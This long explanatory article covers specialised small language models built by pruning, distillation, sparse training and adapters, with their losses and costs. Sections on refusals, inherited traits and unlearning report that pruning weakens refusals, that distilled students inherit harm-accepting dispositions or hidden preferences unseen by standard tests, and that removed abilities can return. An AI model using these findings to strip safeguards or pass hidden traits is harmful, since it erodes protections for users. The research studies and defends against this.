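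The submodel would also be smaller, though by less than the number of active parts suggests. The original has about 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to and from the stream. If its layers have the usual proportions, the stream has 768 entries, and a rank-1 part needs 1,536 parameters in an attention matrix or 3,840 in an MLP matrix. The 1,638 parts would then need between 2.5 and 6.3 million parameters, or 9–22% of the 28 million. The tables hold another 39 million, which an engineer could reduce only by removing tokens that CSS doesn't use.

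Many of the 1,638 parts also serve other kinds of text, so deleting all of them would make the model worse at far more than CSS. To find parts specific to CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for ones that were often active on CSS and rarely on general text. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and others responded to numbers before a unit. Removing such a part made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages. The CSS mechanism combines specific and shared parts, and a specialised model needs both.

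The count of 1,638 depends on the target data as well as the model. If two parts are always active together on the target text, the targeted method may merge them into one. When the researchers targeted only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they found 77 parts, although the same prompts activate 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. Comparing 1,638 with 9,972 may therefore make CSS look simpler than it is. The researchers also stripped the comments from the CSS files to avoid picking up mechanisms for ordinary English, though a useful CSS assistant would have to read those comments.

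Another difficulty is that a network sometimes has two mechanisms that do the same job. The penalty on active parts then favours keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all. In the CSS decomposition, Vigouroux and Sharkey found parts whose removal hurt the submodel but hardly affected the full model, which suggests a hidden backup. This matters most to someone who wants to erase an ability, because the backup would survive. Someone building a specialist model may prefer to leave the duplicate out, unless it handles inputs that the other mechanism can't.

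The largest obstacle is scale. The CSS experiment used a four-layer model, which is tiny by current standards and encodes little about CSS or anything else. In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the tables, the researchers isolated the parts that complete "import numpy as" with "np", a memorised abbreviation that is far simpler than a programming language. They could erase this completion, or swap it with the one for pandas, with almost no effect on other text.

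### Networks trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid having to untangle a network by training one that was less tangled from the start. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

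Researchers tested sparse and ordinary dense models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that could make it reliably, while fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activity over the training data. This is a stricter test than supplying activity from a corrupted prompt, because the rest of the network can no longer respond to the input. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss on Python.

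The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. One neuron in the first layer detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. Deleting the few nodes of such a circuit from the full model severely harms the model's performance on the task.

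A second circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did make mistakes on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Isolating the circuit let them predict a failure on unusual inputs that a test on typical Python files could easily have missed.

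Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and a lower loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some circuits for harder tasks still had neurons that served several functions, and the researchers acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

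Sparse training is therefore no use today for making a specialist that needs little compute, but it does provide evidence about why extraction is difficult. Since a sparse network and a dense one can reach the same loss on Python with circuits of such different sizes, some of the entanglement in dense models must come from how ordinary training arranges their skills rather than from the tasks. The follow-up study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. Both results come from small networks, and the 20 choices are much simpler than writing a program.

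OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the heavy computation of training sparse models from scratch. Gao and colleagues made a start by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit to the signal for ending a line with a colon had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow task instead of on all text, which would need far less computation than explaining a whole frontier model.

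## What specialised models lose

The headline classifier that Ghita and colleagues cut from Qwen fell almost to chance on a general exam, but that might not matter to a trading firm that only needs to classify headlines. Other losses affect the task itself or make the model unsafe to use, and they can occur even when the average task score stays level or rises.

### Unfamiliar inputs within the task

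Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, tested specialised chemistry models on three sets of questions. The in-task set comes from SMolInstruct, which also supplied the training questions. It has 14 kinds of problem, such as predicting the product of a reaction or converting a molecule's name from one notation to another. The in-domain set consists of four general chemistry tests. The out-of-domain set consists of reasoning puzzles, contest mathematics and programming, with no chemistry.

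In one experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote worked answers to the training questions, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the correct ones. As a control, they trained another copy on the same number of Qwen3-8B's own correct answers.

| Model | In-task | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| 14B teacher | 23.8 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 25.8 | 56.3 | 37.3 |
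| Student trained on its own answers | 21.1 | 59.3 | 42.0 |

The student gained 6.5 points on the trained task and lost 3.9 on other chemistry questions, although its teacher was better at both. The student kept all its parameters, so reduced capacity can't explain the loss. Training on narrow questions explains little of it either, since the control lost only about a point. Tu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning was poorly suited to the student.

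Specialising the teacher first can do more damage. The researchers fine-tuned 8B teachers on questions and final answers, without reasoning, and had them write worked answers for students. Unrestricted fine-tuning raised a teacher's in-task score to 59.7, but only 9% of its reasoning traces were well formed, and those averaged 233 words instead of about 2,500. A student trained on its usable answers scored 40.6 in-task but only 46.1 in-domain.

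The remedy is to limit how far the teacher drifts from the original model. Updating only the bottom 4 and top 16 layers of the teacher produced a student that scored 29.5 in-task, 60.5 in-domain and 42.1 out-of-domain. This student was 10 points better than the original on the task, with no real loss elsewhere, but 11 points worse on the task than the student of the unrestricted teacher. Penalising the teacher's KL divergence from the original model gave a similar trade-off, adjustable through the strength of the penalty. The right setting depends on how closely future questions will resemble the training set.

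Some specialised models work well on unfamiliar inputs. The pruned GPT-OSS translator, for example, performed about as well on languages that were not used to choose its experts as on those that were.

### Stored facts

A network has to store facts it can't work out by reasoning, such as the name of a function's third argument. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts whose information content they knew, and found a storage limit of about 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which a model can predict only by memorising it, and enlarged the dataset until the amount memorised stopped growing. They estimated the limit at 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on different transformers and found only about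 0.8 bits, so the figure depends on the model and how it is trained.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. The other two estimates give 450 and 100 megabytes. If each fact is one of a million equally likely answers, storing it takes about 20 bits, so the model has room for 100 million such facts at the middle estimate. Grammar and reasoning also take up some of that room, and the model may not store a fact that appears only a few times in its training data.

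The specialist has plenty of space for one subject. If a programming library has 10,000 functions and each requires 500 bits of facts, the whole library takes 5 million bits, or 0.25% of the specialist's capacity. Breadth is harder to keep, because a general model with 100 billion parameters could store up to 25 gigabytes at the same rate per parameter, and no method of compression could fit more than 1% of that into the specialist. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

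Compression removes rare facts first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters using four random methods, two pruning methods and one that stores weights at lower precision. The models tended to retain longest the capital cities that their training text probably mentioned most often alongside their countries (the median correlation was 0.42). When a damaged model gave the wrong capital, it was usually a more common one. A compressed coding model may likewise replace an obscure function with a popular one that looks plausible.

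Frequency hardly mattered when the prompt contained the answer. In the curvature experiment of Merullo and colleagues, recall also declined much more than the ability to answer from a supplied text. Both results suggest giving a specialised model the relevant documentation in its prompt.

### Hard and long tasks

Developers often hear that compression spares knowledge and damages reasoning. *UniComp* (2026), which compares pruning, distillation and lower-precision weights, found that scores fell least on multiple-choice knowledge tests and most on reasoning. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Before recovery training, the models kept 57–87% of their original scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but at most 7% of their scores on school mathematics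 and on function calling, which requires writing a correct instruction to another program.

Part of this contrast comes from guessing. Llama's MMLU score fell from 32% to about 24%, so it kept 76% of its score but ended up no better than random guessing. A fairer measure subtracts the chance score first. A model that falls from 65% to 45% on a test with four options keeps 69% of its raw score but only half of its score above chance.

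Wang and Bagci re-examined 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks with the same answer format. In one of the nine, Mistral-7B had appeared to lose more on school mathematics than on MMLU as its input grew, but after the correction it had lost 48% of its ability in mathematics and 70% on MMLU. The common claim that reasoning is always the first ability to be lost is therefore too strong.

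Difficulty still matters when the format stays the same. In Wang and Bagci's tests, adding another number to a sum made it more fragile in all 20 comparisons. They also found that a task fails early if the right answer started only slightly ahead of the best wrong one. For example, damage that shifts the scores by 1 nat can overturn a lead of 0.5 nats but not a lead of 3.

Small losses in accuracy also compound over long tasks. If any mistake fails the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61% of 50-step tasks, while a model at 98% completes only 36%. A test of single steps would show a difference of only one percentage point. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but the half-size Kimi-K2 also lost far more on multi-turn tool use than on coding.

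Many failures in agent work are formatting errors. In Wang and Bagci's function-calling test, 68% of the errors caused by damage to the model broke the required format, and 77% of those still contained the right function and arguments. Software that repairs malformed calls might therefore fix about half of all the errors. Recovery training, which Wang and Bagci did not do, can also reteach the format.

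Recovery training restores some abilities much faster than others. After 1 million tokens spread evenly over six kinds of data, the models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned had regained 54–97% of their original function-calling scores but only 15–38% of their mathematics scores. After 4.5 million tokens, mathematics scores reached 29–58% of their original level. The mathematics results may overstate the recovery, because the mathematics training data came from the same collection as the test.

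*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that pruned reasoning models can also reason worse and at greater length. The suggested cause is that engineers use the text of the questions to choose what to prune, although the model spends most of its time continuing its own reasoning. The proposed remedy is to include that reasoning in the data used for pruning.

### Confidence and refusals

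Wang and Bagci found that a damaged model's confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy, and that its wrong answers remain fluent. The researchers looked for a warning sign that would work without labelled answers, but nothing they tried reliably predicted the loss across models. With labelled examples, an engineer can at least measure the overconfidence and often reduce it by raising the temperature.

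Removing layers can also weaken a model's refusals. The four models in the study by Dhoka and colleagues refused 66–97% of unsafe requests before layer removal and 29–51% afterwards. The effect of recovery training then depended on the data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones, such as questions that merely sound dangerous. After recovery training that included safety examples, the pruned model still refused over half of the harmless requests. Without safety examples in the recovery data, it refused only 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

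A single safety score would not show that change. If the score averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, the original Qwen scores 73% and the last version 72%.

Adding refusals to the training data doesn't always make a small model safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), small models trained on a larger model's refusals became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Removing borderline refusals from the data reduced this problem substantially. The models also became worse at school mathematics, and removing those refusals did not fix that.

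Copying a larger model's reasoning may be part of the problem. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. On some prompts, the first sentence of the model's reasoning determined whether it would refuse, and openings with similar meanings led to opposite decisions. One possible explanation in the paper is that the model learned to produce text that resembles deliberation but only partly serves its purpose.

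### Traits that students inherit

A student can also acquire traits that nobody meant to teach it. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They had both versions answer the same science and technology questions and trained smaller models on only the correct answers. They then gave the smaller models scenarios that required choosing between meeting a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

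IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm in 52% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the other teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 31%. Standard tests of whether the students refused harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the two groups, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model.

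Tang and Yen found that much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the effect. Further training on preferred answers made the students more cautious, but those with the harm-accepting teacher were still less cautious than those with the ordinary teacher.

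In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data that have no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything besides numbers, trained a student, which was a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked it about its favourite animal. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 9%.

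The effect was fragile. It depended on the size of the matrices that LoRA adds to the model, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The wolf preference also fell to 13% when they removed the instruction that had preceded every training example. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to the student learning a single direction that, when added to its internal activity, pushes it towards the teacher's preference. In that paper, too, the mechanism was weaker and less consistent when all the weights were trained.

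*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer with full training, in a 160-million-parameter model. It also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and sizes, contrary to the earlier view that teacher and student must share their starting weights. But transfer through numbers between different models was usually small. For Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19% of students had a stronger preference than every control after training. The median gain among those students was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model.

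Transfer was more consistent under on-policy distillation, where a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues had removed mentions of bears from the training text, but the loss still included the teacher's probabilities for animal words. Excluding those words greatly reduced the transfer.

These experiments concern mild preferences, mostly in small models. The *Imprinting* results matter more to someone building a specialised model, because they involve ordinary correct answers and decisions about harm. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also reports that unsafe behaviour can pass from one agent to another even when developers apply safety measures to the training data. So checking the teacher's behaviour before distillation is at least as important as filtering its answers.

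### Abilities that only seem to be gone

Some developers want a specialised model to lose certain abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Unlearning methods train a model to perform badly on the unwanted subject, but a little further training often restores the ability. Michaud and colleagues found a similar weakness in pruning in their parity experiments.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's outputs don't prove an ability is gone, even when they closely match those of a model that never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model,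 trained from random weights to copy the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

The bilingual model's old weights evidently still held something useful for Korean. A new student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that is in the teacher's weights but doesn't show in those outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled that model into a new network. The new network resisted relearning far better than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as well as a model that had never been trained on the unwanted subject.

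This seems to conflict with subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a hidden trait from its teacher's outputs. The results may differ because a preference for wolves takes far fewer bits to convey than a language does. If so, distillation may remove large bodies of knowledge more reliably than simple dispositions.

Engineers who prune a model and then distil into it may not get the same protection, because the student keeps many of its old weights. Lee and colleagues tested a compromise in which they partly overwrite the weights before distillation. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and *N* is random noise, the student starts from

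(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. More erasure made the removal harder to undo but required more training to restore the wanted abilities. In small models, the strongest version matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. The method also slowed relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B, but that model lost about 5 points on MMLU. The researchers suspect that they gave it too little training after the erasure.

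### Testing a specialist

In an average over the task distribution, a small improvement on routine requests can cancel severe losses on rare ones, as in this invented example of a coding assistant:

| Type of request | Share of requests | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Obscure libraries | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Long projects | 2% | 60% | 30% |
| Requests it should refuse | 1% | 97% | 50% |
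| **Average** | | **93.9%** | **93.8%** |

A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 20 long projects and 10 requests the model should refuse, too few to measure either rate well. A tester should collect perhaps 200 of each type and report each score separately. With 200, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Some of the test questions should come from sources unrelated to the training data, as the in-domain chemistry tests did.

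Tests of long tasks should cover the whole task, such as writing a program that runs or holding a conversation over many turns. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) describes a benchmark for compressed models that includes planning, tool use and finding information in inputs of 40,000 tokens. Scores should correct for guessing and separate wrong answers from correct ones in the wrong format.

Accuracy doesn't measure calibration or safety, so the tester has to measure those too. For safety, the tester should report refusals of unsafe requests separately from refusals of harmless ones, and should test decisions like those in the *Imprinting* scenarios. If the specialist is supposed to lack a dangerous ability, the tester should try to restore it by further training at several learning rates, since Lee and colleagues found that good behaviour alone is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

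The tester should also run every test on the original general model and on an ordinary small model the same size as the specialised one. Comparing the two small models shows whether a weakness comes from specialising or from being small.

An engineer can partly predict which tasks a compressed model will do worse on by testing it on a few of them. Wang and Bagci measured how quickly each task failed under random damage, then used four tasks to gauge how badly compression had damaged a particular model. Their predictions for the other 12 tasks were typically off by 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 when assuming that every task declines equally. The method worked only for short answers, so it can't replace the tests of long programs and agent work.

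## When a specialised model is cheaper

A specialised model usually costs less per token to run than a large general one, but its owner also has to pay to build, test and maintain it. Whether it saves money depends mainly on how many tokens the owner needs and how cheap the general alternative is.

### The break-even volume

Let *F* be the one-off cost of the specialist, including the teacher's outputs, training and evaluation, and let *M* be its yearly upkeep. Let *c*ₗ be the cost per million tokens of the large general model and *c*ₛ that of the specialist. In its first year, the specialist saves money only if the owner uses more than

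(*F* + *M*) / (*c*ₗ − *c*ₛ) million tokens.

Computing is often a small part of *F*. Ghita and colleagues' main dataset has about 485,000 labelled examples and 2.6 billion tokens. By the usual estimates, one training pass over it takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations for their 5.2-billion-parameter student, plus 1.7 × 10²⁰ to get the teacher's probabilities. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about a week, for roughly $500 at $3 an hour. Generating the teacher's answers costs more, and so do failed attempts, but the largest expense is likely to be paying the people who collect the data, run the training and test the result.

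Suppose that *F* is $60,000, *M* is $40,000, and the rented GPU can process 30 million tokens an hour. Then *c*ₛ is $0.10 if the GPU is always busy and $0.50 if it is busy a fifth of the time. These figures are invented, but the general models' prices below come from OpenAI's late 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, and assume three input tokens for every output token.

| General model | Price per million tokens | Break-even, GPU always busy | Break-even, GPU busy a fifth of the time |
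|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $20.00 | 5.0 billion tokens | 5.1 billion tokens |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $4.00 | 25.6 billion | 28.6 billion |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $2.00 | 52.6 billion | 66.7 billion |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | 1,000 billion | never |

The cost of a specialised model should be compared with that of the cheapest general model that does the task well enough. A specialist pays off soonest on tasks that need Astra, but a small model is least likely to match a large one on those tasks. If a task is easy enough for a small specialist, a small general model such as Luna may handle it too, in which case the specialist would save almost nothing.

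The headline classifier is a good example. Its prompt, which defines every event type and gives an example of each, is around 2,000 tokens long. Providers charge much less for text their servers have already processed, and Luna's rate for this cached input is $0.01 per million tokens. Labelling a million headlines with Luna, without written reasoning, would therefore cost about $25. The $100,000 needed for a specialist's first year would pay for labelling 4 billion headlines with Luna. A developer would still have to check Luna's accuracy, but a few hundred headlines labelled by experts would be enough for a first test.

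Caching matters even more for coding agents, which send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) puts cache reads at 96–99% of the tokens these agents use. If 97% of tokens are cached, 2% are new input and 1% are output, GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $0.24 per million tokens instead of $4. A specialist's server can cache text too, but it could then save at most $0.24 per million tokens towards *F* and *M*.

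### Passing hard inputs back to the large model

A specialist that can't handle every input needs a fallback. In a cascade, it tries everything first and the large model redoes what it fails. If a share *h* of the tokens goes back to the large model, the saving per million tokens falls from *c*ₗ − *c*ₛ to

(1 − *h*)*c*ₗ − *c*ₛ.

The next table uses GPT-6.1 Sol as the large model, a specialist at $0.50 and a company that needs 60 billion tokens a year.

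| Share passed back | Saving per million tokens | Break-even volume | First-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.50 | 28.6 billion | $110,000 saved |
| 10% | $3.10 | 32.3 billion | $86,000 saved |
| 30% | $2.30 | 43.5 billion | $38,000 saved |
| 50% | $1.50 | 66.7 billion | $10,000 lost |
| 70% | $0.70 | 142.9 billion | $58,000 lost |

Hard requests also tend to be long. If a fifth of requests are hard and each uses three times as many tokens as an easy one, the hard requests account for 43% of the tokens.

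*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cascade on real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, using recorded runs of two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash with 30 billion parameters and GLM-4.7 with 355 billion. The small model solved 62% of the easy tasks, 36% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones, so more than half of all tasks went to the large model, which started from scratch.

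The cascade still reduced the total from 2,585 GPU-hours to 2,160, a saving of 16.4%. On easy tasks it saved 33.5%. The average time per task rose from 42 minutes to 85, which may be acceptable for work that runs overnight but not for a programmer waiting for the result.

An alternative to a cascade is a router, which predicts which inputs are hard and sends them straight to the large model. This avoids paying for a first attempt by the small model that would probably fail. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a perfect router using human ratings of difficulty, it saved 17.9%, only slightly more than the cascade. They conclude that training a router may not be worth the effort.

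Their cascade passed a task on if the small model's solution failed the benchmark's own tests, which a company fixing a new bug wouldn't have. The best time limit for the small model was the longest they tried, two hours, which suggests that the cascade relied more on the tests than on the time limit to decide which tasks to pass on. Without the tests, it would accept some wrong solutions that look finished. A company would need good tests of its own, a reviewer, or a small model whose confidence is reliable, but compressed models are often overconfident.

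### Memory, compute and delay

A single price per token does not separately show what the owner pays for memory to hold the model, what the owner pays for the arithmetic on each token, and how long users wait for the answer. Compression can reduce one of these without reducing the others.

In the translation models that Martin and colleagues made by pruning GPT-OSS-20B, the router still sends each token to four experts per layer. The most heavily pruned version has only four experts per layer and 4.2 billion parameters in total, so every other version also uses roughly 4.2 billion parameters per token.

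| Experts deleted | GPU memory in use | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 GiB | about 4.2 billion |
| 50% | 23.9 GiB | about 4.2 billion |
| 75% | 15.0 GiB | about 4.2 billion |
| 87.5% | 10.5 GiB | about 4.2 billion |

Deleting 87.5% of the experts cut memory use by three quarters, but every version needs about 8.4 billion operations per token, so the pruned models should be hardly any faster for a single user.

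The memory saving is valuable if it lets the model fit on a cheaper machine. A graphics card with 24 GiB could run the version with a quarter of its experts, but not the full model at the same precision. Engineers can also save memory by lowering the precision, either instead of removing experts or as well. These measurements used two bytes per parameter. At half a byte per parameter, the full model's weights would take about 10.5 gigabytes.

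Removing experts may speed up a busy server. If 32 users each need one token and the router spreads its choices evenly, the GPU has to read nearly all of a layer's 32 experts from memory to serve them. With only eight experts per layer, it has much less to read. The arithmetic stays the same, so the gain would shrink on a server limited by arithmetic.

The headline classifier, pruned from a dense model, needs about a sixth as much memory and arithmetic as its teacher. It also has 33 layers, down from 64, which should make it respond faster because layers run one after another. But if a specialised model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before a two-word label, most of the delay comes from generating the reasoning.

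### Many specialists on one base

A company with 20 narrow tasks doesn't necessarily need 20 separate networks. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a small correction, called an adapter:

*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*.

If *W* has *d*₁ rows and *d*₂ columns, *B* is *d*₁ × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*₂. The rank *r* is a small number such as 32, and α sets the strength of the correction. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and *r* is 32, *B* and *A* together have about 262,000 parameters, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in *W*. A server can hold one copy of *W* and apply a different adapter to each request.

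Suppose the base model has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it takes 16 gigabytes, and each adapter takes 0.25 gigabytes. The base and 20 adapters then fit in 21 gigabytes. Twenty full copies of the model would take 320 gigabytes, and 20 separate models with 1 billion parameters each would take 40. However, the small models need only an eighth as much arithmetic per token, because every request to an adapter runs through the whole base.

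Adapters are a good choice when many tasks each get little traffic. The tasks share one server, which keeps its GPU busier than if each task had its own, mostly idle server. A separate small model is better for a single task with enormous traffic, where most of the cost is computation.

A larger base model doesn't guarantee a better specialist. In the headline experiment, an adapter on the unpruned teacher reached a macro F1 of 0.706, compared with 0.776 for the smallest student in the main experiment, although Ghita and colleagues trained the two differently. An adapter also works only with the base it was trained on, so every adapter needs retraining if pruning changes the shape of the base's matrices or the owner moves to a different model.

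### Small models inside agents

Agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan, use tools and write output. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these calls are too narrow to need a large model. An agent might ask its model thousands of times to extract a date or fill in a form, always in the same format. A small model can learn that format by fine-tuning on examples from the agent's logs. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples per task as a rule of thumb.

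Belcak and colleagues cite estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They accept that large models may understand language better in general, but argue that an agent can break a problem into steps so simple that this hardly matters. They would still use a large model for open conversation and difficult planning.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that specialised small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company, 40% in the workflow tool Open Operator, and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs. The researchers based these estimates on reading how each system works, and did not test them by replacing the calls and measuring the results. The paper comes from Nvidia, which sells GPUs and develops small models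 and software for running them, and it cites several of these products as evidence. Nvidia therefore has a commercial interest in small models, though it also profits from large ones.

Later experiments support a limited version of the argument. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) describes a program, written by a large model, that sends narrow questions to a small model as it runs. For answers in a fixed format, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as a 9-billion-parameter one in 91.6% of calls, while the larger model matched its own earlier answers in 97.0%. But the paper also reports that models this small solved no tasks when they had to direct the agent themselves.

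The software around a model, often called the harness, also matters. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that small models often do poorly in a harness designed for a large one. After the researchers adapted the harness, a small model matched a large one at 8% of the cost. Adapting the harness doesn't require distillation or pruning, so a developer could try it before paying for a specialised model. Splitting the work among several small models may help less. Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that a single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams of agents added expense for little gain.

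Small models are harder to justify on price alone for long tasks. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites research confirming that small errors compound over such tasks. If a cheap agent fails more often and a person has to find and redo the failed work, an hour of that person's time can cost more than the agent saved on tokens.

### Falling prices and changing tasks

The break-even formula assumes that *c*ₗ stays the same for a year, but in 2026 some general models became much cheaper within weeks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June, it cost $2.25 per million tokens at the mix used above. According to Woolf's timeline, the price fell to $0.45 on 30 July, and GPT-6 Luna replaced the model at $0.20 on 22 September. A developer who started a specialist in June at $0.50 per million tokens would have expected to break even at 57 billion tokens a year, but five weeks later the general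 model was cheaper per token than the specialist.

OpenAI aimed these price cuts at work that suits specialised models. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists document analysis and the classification of customer interactions among the jobs that general models can now do economically at scale. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at the same price as GPT-6 Luna, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *AI API pricing* (2025). This competition makes a quick reversal of the cuts less likely.

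Not all prices are falling. IntuitionLabs also reports that the price of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027, when an introductory rate ends. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on a marketplace for AI models and found 129 price cuts and 123 rises that month, while 83% of the models kept the same price. But this count follows each model separately, so it leaves out savings from new models that do the same work for less, which account for much of the fall in prices. Customers of a general model can switch to its successor by changing a setting, while the owner of a specialist must rebuild it to benefit from better small models.

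Upkeep grows with the number of specialised models. At $40,000 each, ten of them cost $400,000 a year before they process any tokens. Belcak and colleagues concede that it is harder to keep specialised servers busy and that cost estimates often leave out the staff who run them. They say "the jury is still out" on whether large shared services will remain cheaper.

A specialised model can also take more work to update when its task changes. If a trading firm wants the headline classifier to recognise a new type of event, it can add a line to a general model's prompt, but for a specialist it has to find or generate examples, relabel relevant headlines that used to count as "other", retrain the model and repeat the tests. A coding specialist needs similar work when a library changes, unless the new documentation fits in its prompt.

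### Replacing specialists with general models

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, the largest recent retreat from specialised models. The service opened for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. In May 2026 the company closed it to new customers. Existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January, when the base models shut down. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

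Switching to Luna will reduce running costs for many customers. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $1.40 per million tokens at the same mix of input and output, seven times as much as Luna. Even an owner who has already paid for the training would save money by switching, if Luna does the job as well. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two on representative requests first. Fine-tuning specialised these models' behaviour without making them smaller, so their failure to stay competitive doesn't show that a distilled model would fail too.

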